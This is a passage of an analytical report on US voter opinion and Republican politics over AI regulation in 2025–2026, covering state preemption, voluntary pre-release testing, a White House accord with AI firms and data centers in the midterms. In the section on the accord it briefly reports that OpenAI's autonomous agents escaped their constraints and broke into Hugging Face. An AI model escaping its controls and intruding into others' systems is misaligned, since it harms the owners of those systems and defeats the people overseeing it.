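| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year preemption of state AI rules in the budget bill | 59% opposed | 50% opposed, 31% in favour |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Blocking states from regulating AI for ten years | 55% opposed, 18% in favour | Opposed by more than 20 points |
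| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking states through a military spending bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favour | 43% opposed, 25% in favour |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state | No figure |
| Building America's Future, December 2025 | One national standard or a different one in each state | 53% national, 33% state | National ahead by double digits |

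### Why both results can be true

The polls offered different choices. Agreeing to "block states" meant having no state AI rules, with no promise of federal ones. Fabrizio Ward offered a federal standard as one option, and even its option favouring the states mentioned "national regulations" from which a state might depart. Neither of Fabrizio Ward's options matched the situation in December 2025, when Congress had passed no general AI law and states were regulating AI on their own.

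These figures are possible even if few voters hold both views. If 57% oppose blocking the states and 53% prefer one national standard, the two groups add up to 110% of voters, so at least 10% must hold both views. The other 90% could hold only one each. The overlap could be even smaller among Trump voters. In Politico's spring 2026 poll, 59% of them said the federal government should set AI regulations and 24% said the states should. Combined with the 43% who opposed blocking the states, this means that as few as 2% could hold both views.

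Many voters probably do hold both views, because they don't see state and federal regulation as alternatives. In the survey for Common Sense Media, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a survey that asked about each level of government separately. In that survey, 51% gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility and 39% gave the states the same. The best evidence comes from TechNet's own questionnaire, in which 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial for companies operating in several states and that each state could still deal with its own residents' concerns. Only 13% disagreed. That statement describes a federal law that leaves room for state laws, which is quite different from what the industry was asking Congress for in 2025.

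Preferring a national standard doesn't imply trust in Congress either. In the Echelon survey, 53% of voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. The word "politicians" surely reduced support for Congress somewhat, just as the number 50 reduces support for the states in TechNet's question.

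Congress is divided between a federal law that cancels stricter state laws and a federal minimum that states may exceed, but none of these pollsters offered respondents that choice. A respondent who wants "one national standard" could favour either. According to Politico, Democrats have largely resisted federal safeguards weaker than the ones states already have, and many would rather wait for the outcome of the November election.

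The poll questions also don't specify how strict the national standard would be. Trump's order calls for one that is "minimally burdensome". Fabrizio Ward's question did not mention strictness, and its sponsor promoted the result as good news for candidates who want a national standard that protects children and empowers parents. Other surveys suggest that Republican voters want a demanding standard. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report on a survey for the Democratic-aligned project Navigator, found that 59% of Republicans favoured more AI regulation in the week before Trump signed the order. In a University of Maryland survey of one closely fought district, Colorado's 8th, 84% of Republicans supported a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs and enforce regulations.

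After the Senate vote, four political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst argued in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) that the politicians had come to agree with the public. They cited their own April survey, in which 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats supported strict government regulation of AI. After they controlled for age, income, ideology and other characteristics, party made no significant difference. But they hadn't asked which level of government should regulate AI, so a supporter of strict federal preemption could cite the same 54%.

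### Florida and Utah

Early in 2026 the dispute moved to two Republican-governed states. In Florida, DeSantis pushed for an AI "bill of rights" that would have placed safeguards on the industry. He also resisted the White House over the state's right to pass AI laws. But he couldn't get his own party in the state to pass the proposal, and by the spring it had failed. Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers of Florida's legislature, so Democrats could not have stopped it on their own.

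In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced House Bill 286, which would have required companies that build the most advanced models to publish their plans for limiting harm to children and the public. In a one-sentence memo to Republican lawmakers, the White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". Fiefia told Politico that he was disappointed to see "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discourage states from dealing with problems in their own communities.

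The Institute for Family Studies accused the White House of breaking its word on child safety. The accusation is fair, with some qualification. Fiefia's bill covered catastrophic harm to the public as well as harm to children, and Trump had told the Commerce Department to examine laws including those that compel AI companies to disclose information. A narrower bill about children alone might have fared better, but the White House never said so. It called Fiefia's bill unfixable, which ruled out narrowing it by amendment.

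Sacks had defended the December order as a way to block "woke" AI rules from states run by Democrats. A Utah Republican's proposal to require the publication of safety plans is hard to describe that way. It is more plausible that the administration objected to state rules for advanced models in general, whichever party wrote them.

Most Utah voters appeared to agree with Fiefia in the institute's survey. In December 2025 it interviewed 6,200 voters across the country, including more than 500 in Utah, one of six states where it interviewed extra people. In Utah, 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. If about half of the Utah sample was Republican, the margin of error for the 63% is roughly six points either way, so it is fairly certain that most Utah Republicans held this view.

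The institute also showed voters statements about AI by well-known people, without the names. In Utah, only 23% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI is quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has created. Slightly more, 30%, agreed with Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies can win, and 29% disagreed. Pope Leo XIV's appeal for AI systems that reflect justice and reverence for life was by far the most popular, but that proves little because hardly anyone opposes justice. The even split on Sacks's statement is more informative, because the statement described White House policy in its most attractive terms and Utah is heavily Republican.

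The institute inferred that House Bill 286 would be popular because majorities wanted to fine AI companies for harming children or causing catastrophes, but it did not ask about the bill. Public Opinion Strategies, a Republican polling firm, did ask and found 90% in favour. Support would probably have fallen after a campaign against the bill.

### Trump's voters in the spring of 2026

Politico's poll of spring 2026 suggests that Trump's voters agree with him more about who should regulate AI than about how much. The poll found that 59% wanted the federal government to set the rules, and about three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies to work out. Only 13% said it should stay out and let the market decide. The broad-principles option is loose enough that a company that writes its own safety policy could claim to be following it. Still,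 Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

The same poll separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. Asked to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as fast as possible, even with fewer safeguards, 54% of the non-MAGA group chose safety. The MAGA group split evenly, with 42% choosing each option. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 51% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA voters, and 43% thought the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead, compared with 55% of MAGA voters. Trump voters as a whole split 42% to 42% over whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

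These differences fit a party in which the voters closest to Trump are also closest to his policy, though even among them no majority put speed first. These voters may have adopted the policy from him, or they may always have liked fast growth and disliked regulation.

### Republicans on both sides

Kratsios said in March 2026 that he hoped to get a federal framework through that year, but by July Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The accord that Trump signed with six AI companies in September was voluntary, so it could not override state laws. As of October 2026, state AI laws still applied unless a court had blocked them or the state had replaced them, as Colorado had.

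Prominent Republicans split over preemption. Trump, Sacks, Kratsios, Cruz, Guthrie and Scalise wanted to block state AI laws. Sanders, Cox and DeSantis opposed preemption, as did allies in Washington such as Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. The Daily Herald reported that Hawley, Sanders and DeSantis were among a growing number of Republicans who argued that AI's rapid growth could undermine the party's populist appeal. Some in that group wanted rules to protect teenagers from chatbots, workers from automation and households from the higher electricity bills that data centers can cause.

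The governors' resistance is weak evidence that voters had influenced them. Preemption would have taken power from governors and cancelled laws that some of them had signed, which was reason enough to oppose it regardless of public opinion. Their opposition still reduced the party's risk of losing votes over the dispute. A Trump voter in Arkansas who disliked the moratorium could side with her Republican governor against it, so she had little reason to punish Republicans as a whole.

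## Government testing of AI models before release, 2026

In May 2026, while the White House was still fighting state AI laws, some of Trump's officials proposed a federal rule under which the government would test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before the public could use them. Within a month the White House had made the tests voluntary, and as of October federal law did not require any company to take part.

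### From a drug-style test to a voluntary one

The proposal followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. In April Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners for defensive use, according to the AI Policy Institute. By 5 May the White House was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

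Hassett compared the policy to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse to approve a drug, and a company that sells it anyway breaks the law. Biden's order gave the government no such power over AI models, so for a few days Hassett, a senior Trump official, was describing a stricter policy than the one Trump had repealed.

By 21 May, when Trump was due to sign the order, officials had settled for "a voluntary framework" under which companies could share new models with the government, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Trump postponed the signing while executives he had invited to the ceremony were travelling to Washington. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One anonymous source told Axios that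 Sacks "hated it" and that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump himself said that he disliked parts of the order and feared it would make American companies lose their lead over China.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The main change to the testing plan cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added a clause stating that this does not create a mandatory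 licence or preclearance requirement, so developers do not have to contact the government. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, whereas polls on testing usually mention biological weapons as well.

The law firm Skadden saw the framework as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from leading developers in 2023 (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

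The companies and the administration agreed on the details at the White House on 4 August, but the administration did not plan to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported some of the terms, citing people familiar with the talks. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt, which would leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. While the government reviews a model, the company's employees would have limited access to it, which would restrict firms that use their unreleased models internally.

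Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, criticized the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime" that might prove more burdensome than Biden's. He has a point that companies may feel pressure to comply. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" about two months before the May plan, and after seeing that, its competitors may not feel free to refuse a request from Washington. But such pressure only affects companies that need something from the government, and because the terms are secret, voters can't tell whether it is working.

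### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In July, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and by September some of the industry's leaders were calling for a slower pace. Trump disagreed, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He also repeated his argument about China and said that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The law enforcement argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach very well, because OpenAI's own agents did the hacking.

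On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of checks, set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
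2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The government does no testing under the accord. It doesn't appoint the auditors, and there is no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. But the text he signed concedes that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

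Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The force will coordinate the government's dealings with groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, three months after the midterm elections. Clayton had already rejected calls for a pause in AI development, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

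| Step | What it obliges companies to do | What it obliges the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for formal vetting, early May | Nothing, because Trump never signed it | Nothing |
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing, though developers may offer models for review | Set a classified threshold and design a voluntary framework within 60 days |
| Unpublished framework, August | Nothing by law, though participants reportedly accept limits on their own access during a review | Review the models that companies submit |
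| Accord, 29 September | Nothing enforceable, though six companies promised controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Nothing | Report within 120 days |

### What Republicans told pollsters in May

Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters for ARI between 8 and 10 May, a few days after news of the testing plan. Respondents were told that Trump was considering a plan to "allow" the federal government to test advanced systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it while 12% opposed it. The question did not mention whether companies would have to submit their models. Supporters could therefore be content with the voluntary order that Trump signed in June, so the figure is a poor measure of any gap between him and Republican voters.

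A later, more useful question in the same survey offered three options. 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. There was no "not sure" option, so the 71% includes some people without a firm view. The survey also found that 81% thought the government should have the authority to delay a release if security experts had found a serious cyber or biological threat. It's hard to say no to that question because the experts in it have already found the threat. The result is still relevant because Trump disclaimed this kind of power in June.

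ARI also asked respondents to choose between statements by two Trump appointees: Sacks's "we've got to let the private sector cook" and a promise by the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to make sure "that things stay safe". Respondents preferred Bessent's statement by 71% to 12%. The comparison was lopsided because his statement promised safety, while Sacks's relied on slang.

ARI had an interest in these results. The same week, it wrote to the White House recommending mandatory tests, federal contracts that depend on passing security reviews, and a permanent enforcement structure in the Commerce Department, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. The press release presented the poll as proof that Republican voters agreed with Trump, presumably the framing most likely to persuade him.

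### Whether Trump's name raised support

Pollsters asked Republicans about pre-release testing at least five times in the first half of 2026, and only ARI named Trump.

| Poll | Who was behind the testing in the question | Did respondents read an argument against it? | Republicans in favour | Republicans opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January | Congress | Yes | 76% | 11% |
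| ARI, May | Trump | No | 77% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The federal government, with AI companies | Yes | 65% | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | White House officials | Yes | 66% | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Congress | Yes | 72% | 14% |

ARI's question is most similar to the first June question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which was also about government tests for national security risks. Support was 12 points higher for ARI's question. But the institute's respondents had just read that testing might slow American AI and give the government too much influence over private companies, while ARI's had read no objections. That difference must explain some of the 12 points, so the effect of Trump's name is probably much smaller.

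The January poll also suggests that the majority did not depend on Trump. In AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), 76% of Republicans supported a bill in Congress to require safety tests before release, months before Trump considered any testing plan. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) explains that the sample came from ten closely fought House districts, so it doesn't represent Republicans nationally. The same question got 72% in a national sample in June, a difference that could be due to chance. ARI's own survey also suggests that support did not depend on Trump, since 85% of respondents favoured compulsory third-party audits in a question that used the same scale as the testing question and did not mention him.

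Party loyalty does appear in answers about existing federal testing. In the June survey, Democrats and Republicans supported the congressional bill equally, at 72%, but support for testing that the federal government was already doing was lower, at 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The prospect of the Trump administration running the tests seems to have put off Democrats more than it attracted Republicans. Neither sponsor mentioned Trump to a random half of the sample, as researchers do in experiments on leader cues, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of his name. They also do not show how Republicans would have answered had they heard Trump arguing against mandatory tests.

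### The forced choices of June

Eight days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the AI Policy Institute began asking 1,007 likely voters whether companies should have to submit their most advanced AI models for government testing before release. Republicans chose "required review" over "voluntary review", the order's approach, by 62% to 24%.

Three other pairs produced almost the same result. Republicans preferred standards that the government sets and checks over standards that companies set and check themselves, by 61% to 25%. They preferred a formal safety review, described in the question as like the review of new drugs, over light-touch oversight by 64% to 24%, and a focus on safety review over one on AI opportunity by 62% to 23%.

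The institute describes its research as independent and says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but its question about required and voluntary review didn't mention delay, cost or China. In the pair about opportunity, the safety option came with a list of cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The institute wrote the questions itself and recruited respondents from opt-in online panels. About 339 respondents were Republicans, so the margin of error for the 62% is roughly five points.

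Better wording would probably narrow these leads, but many people would have to change their answers to reverse a 38-point lead. Pollsters with less at stake found similar attitudes. In a May survey by a Democratic and a Republican firm, 77% of Republicans prioritised protecting the public interest, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026).

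### Hawley, Bannon and Sacks

Some prominent populists want to go further than Trump. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who opposed preemption, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now a broadcaster, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

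Hawley's bill is close to what most Republicans choose in polls, while their support for Bannon's position depends on how the question is asked. In the June survey, 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is nearly what Bannon signed. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safeguards, 18% chose the ban and 69% chose the safeguards. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 56% chose the ban.

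Sacks helped to derail the May order, and although he stepped down as AI czar earlier in 2026, he still advises Trump. KUNR reports that in September he backed the warnings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the idea of a slowdown, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Hawley had also accepted by then that the companies might need to slow down, but he wants the government to have a say even if the companies object, whereas Sacks thinks they can decide for themselves.

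Sacks's reply to the companies is fair, since Amodei or Altman could delay a model tomorrow. But a company that delays alone loses customers to those that don't, which is one of the main reasons companies ask for a rule that binds their competitors too.

Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in talking Trump out of the order in calls before the planned May signing. This is awkward for a populist president because he sided with two rich technology investors over most of his party's voters, which populists usually accuse other politicians of doing.

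### How much of the gap the accord closes

Most Republicans want compulsory testing of advanced models before release. Trump has moved towards their position on testing. His government has offered to review models since June, and he has endorsed outside audits since September. But he has hardly moved on making tests compulsory, which his own order rules out.

On ARI's three-way question, 12% of Republicans want no testing standards, 17% want companies to test their systems voluntarily, and 71% want a legal requirement. If Trump started 2026 with roughly the position of the 12%, the accord moves him to roughly the position of the 17%, still short of the legal requirement most Republicans want.

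This may be a little harsh on the accord, because voluntary testing in ARI's question meant that companies test their own systems, whereas the signatories have promised an independent auditor. Some of the 71% may have cared more about independent testing than about a legal requirement, and no pollster had asked them about a voluntary promise with outside audits. Six of the largest companies have signed, so if they all keep their word, many of the most powerful American models will get an independent audit, which Biden's order never required.

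The accord is weak when a company doesn't comply. Suppose one of the six companies finds, a week before a launch, that its new model can break into hospital networks. Its controls team and its auditor report this to the board committee responsible for getting the problem fixed, but the rest of the board wants to launch, and the company does. Trump could call the company immoral, but under the accord no one could fine it or stop the release. Many voters seem to expect something like this. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of 1,690 adults said that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said that they mainly protect the public. The poll also found that 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system.

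A law based on the accord could follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have similar layers of checks on their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish companies that neglect these checks. Clayton chaired the commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how such a system works. His remarks so far have been about being first, but if his report recommended similar compulsory checks for AI and Congress agreed, most of the gap on testing would close.

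## The November 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the start of December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships, giving them 30 of the 50. Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

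AI was barely an issue in earlier national campaigns, so these elections were the first real chance to see whether a party loses votes over it. They were an imperfect test because Republicans also had to answer for high prices and an unpopular war with Iran, and the AI issue voters heard most about was where to put data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

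### AI in the campaigns

Campaigns and outside groups spent about $173 million on advertising about data centers, almost all of it negative (Clark, *Data Centers Are on the Ballot*, 2026). In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. One of his advertisements called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Brown won 50% to 45% in a state that Trump had carried three times.

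Husted pointed out that Brown had once supported data centers himself, and he introduced a bill to protect other electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centers with power. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, opposed property tax breaks for data centers and wanted them to provide their own energy. His Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, went further and called for a pause on new data centers until they met conditions on energy and the environment.

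Trump defended data centers, saying that communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor". Many Republican candidates had backed away from unrestricted construction by election day, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Trump therefore disagreed with many of his own party's candidates on data centers, as well as with voters.

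The AI industry also spent money on the elections. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. Brockman personally gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Donations like these make it easy for Democrats to portray Republicans as the industry's party, though the network's affiliates supported candidates of both parties.

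### The data-center ballot measures

Voters in 41 local contests decided measures on data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Counts differ slightly, and some measures were only loosely about AI. For example, The Conversation's count includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

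Gardner (2026) notes in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. The state is unusual. It has more than 250 data centers, and its local governments had passed 125 moratoriums on new ones before the vote, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. It also has an organised movement. Conserve Ohio, a committee founded by a Republican and a left-leaning independent, helped put bans on large data centers on the ballot in ten towns.

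People mostly gather signatures where they are angry and think they can win, so the 40 out of 41 result is weak evidence about towns that never held a vote. It also doesn't show that nearly everyone in the towns that did vote opposed data centers. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults in the state opposed data centers in their communities, and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on their power use. If 57% of voters in every Ohio town favoured restrictions, the restrictions would pass in every town.

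The party breakdown of the local results is more useful for measuring the gap. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said he saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in the places that passed restrictions. Many of these votes were binding, and voters had heard from neighbours who wanted the jobs or the tax revenue, so the results are better evidence of what Republicans want than an approval question in a poll.

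### Whether AI moved votes

CNN's poll of nearly 80,000 voters is the best evidence that AI mattered to the result. The 23% who called AI data centers crucial to their vote backed Democrats by 66% to 31%, a lead of 35 points. The figures for men and women in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) imply a Democratic lead of about 10 points among all House voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centers either crucial or a major factor. The CNN, CBS and NBC figures probably come from the same interviews, so they should not be treated as confirming one another.

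By contrast, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In an October NBC poll, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Poll | What respondents had to do | Result for AI or data centers |
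|---|---|---|
| CNN voter poll | Say how much data centers mattered to their vote | 23% crucial |
| Same question, as CBS reported it | The same, counting "major factor" as well | Over half |
| NBC, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1%, the lowest option |
| CNN voter poll, top issue | Choose from six issues, none of them AI | No result possible |

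Most of the difference comes from the question format. CNN asked about each factor separately, so voters could call more than one crucial. Among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% called the cost of living crucial, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. Cygnal and NBC asked voters for the single biggest factor.

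The CNN and Cygnal figures can both be accurate if about 22 of every 23 people who call data centers crucial care more about something else. For example, a voter in Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, might tell CNN that prices, corruption and data centers are all crucial, which would put her among the 23% who call data centers crucial. If she then told Cygnal that prices drove her vote, she would also be among the 99% who did not name data centers.

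The 1% is probably too low a measure of AI's influence, because issues overlap. Reason argues that voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity bills, and someone angry about her bill will choose the cost of living from a list of issues. The 23% is certainly too high, because many of those voters were Democrats who would have voted for their party anyway.

None of these questions measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue, which is what matters for politicians. To account for the whole Democratic lead of about 10 points nationally, AI would have had to switch about 5% of all voters from one party to the other, which is hard to believe. Brown's lead in Ohio was about 5 points, so 2.5% of voters switching would have been enough. If 23% of Ohioans called data centers crucial, about one in nine of them would have had to change sides. That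 is possible, though Cygnal's 1% would rule it out if it were a true upper limit.

Survey researchers writing for The Conversation tried to isolate the effect of opposition to data centers on voting. In August they had surveyed 1,000 adults, and among those who opposed a data center in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But causation could run the other way. A Republican who turned against Trump over Iran may have begun to dislike the things he promotes, including data centers. She would still have described herself to the researchers as a conservative Republican, so controlling for party and ideology would not account for her change of view.

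Other evidence suggests that data centers were a weak campaign issue. Operatives in both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising also tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason attributed this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the message.

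Democrats did not win much trust on AI either. About half of their House voters thought that neither party could handle it better. Climate Power, an advocacy group, reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But a voter can prefer the Democrats on data centers and still think they don't know what to do about AI.

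AI probably changed few votes nationally, but it may have helped decide a handful of close races. Ohio's Senate race is the most likely example.

### Data centers and safety rules

Opposing a data center near one's home is different from wanting legal duties on AI developers. A data center ban in Sunbury would leave Amazon free to build elsewhere and would not require any company to test its models, while a law requiring pre-release testing would not stop the Sunbury campus.

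The reasons people give for opposing data centers are mostly local. When The Conversation's researchers asked respondents why they were opposed, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Opinions of data centers and AI are still linked. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. Among Democratic House voters, 88% opposed a local data center and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least 23% opposed a data center without thinking AI would mostly hurt society.

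Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a new data center in their area, and most of them voted Republican anyway. In The Conversation's survey, 52% of Republicans were opposed. Opposition was lower among Trump's core supporters in an October CNBC poll. Among those who identify with the MAGA movement, 40% would oppose a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% would support it (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026). Among all Republicans and Republican leaners, 24% would support one.

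On regulation, the October poll in Georgia is the most useful because it put both subjects to the same people, and because the University of Georgia conducted it by telephone between 7 and 15 October, soon after Trump's accord with the six AI companies. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported these results:

| Georgia likely voters, October 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to regulate AI, instead of companies regulating themselves | 61% | 82% |
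| Oppose building more data centers for AI | 47% | 79% |

At least 14% of Georgia's Republicans must therefore want more regulation without opposing more data centers. The parties are 21 points apart on regulation and 32 points apart on data centers, which is some evidence that safety rules are the less partisan issue. Data centers still got most of the attention in the campaign.

The regulation question is close to a test of support for the accord, in which Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. A week or two later, 61% of Republicans in a closely fought state chose the opposite position. Some of them may not have heard of the accord, and the question did not mention Trump.

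In CNBC's poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Both options are compatible with regulation, and the first explicitly has Congress working on it, so the 55% does not measure opposition to rules.

These voters were the least likely to abandon the party. In ABC's tables, 99% of MAGA Republicans voted for the Republican House candidate, compared with 85% of other Republicans. Politico's spring poll had found that Trump voters outside the MAGA movement were more supportive of safe and well-regulated AI than those inside it. The Republicans most likely to leave were therefore also the most likely to disagree with Trump about AI, though they disagree with him about many other things, presumably including the war.

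A Republican primary in Utah offers a small but more direct test. In June, Doug Fiefia, the state representative whose AI safety bill the White House had called "unfixable" in February, challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). State primaries depend on many local issues, and nothing shows that he won because of AI, but the White House's opposition to his bill evidently didn't stop most Republican primary voters from backing him.

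### How Republicans explained the defeat

According to Smith's *Muddled midterm strategy scuppered Republican campaign before it started*, Vice President Vance publicly blamed the war with Iran for the Republicans' result, and Trump largely agreed the day after the election. James Blair, who oversaw Trump's midterm strategy, had warned in July that Republicans could not keep the House without a lasting ceasefire and lower petrol prices.

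Unnamed Republicans gave much the same account to Zeteo, a left-leaning outlet. *Republicans Groan* (2026) reports that all of them blamed rising costs, almost all blamed the war, and a significant number also blamed the mass deportations directed by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Zeteo's readers would welcome this account and anonymous sources may have grudges, but conservatives writing under their own names offered similar explanations. In *From Dynamism To Diatribe*, an essay for the conservative outlet American Greatness, Matthews (2026) blamed high prices, weak candidates and a party that had replaced its programme with devotion to Trump.

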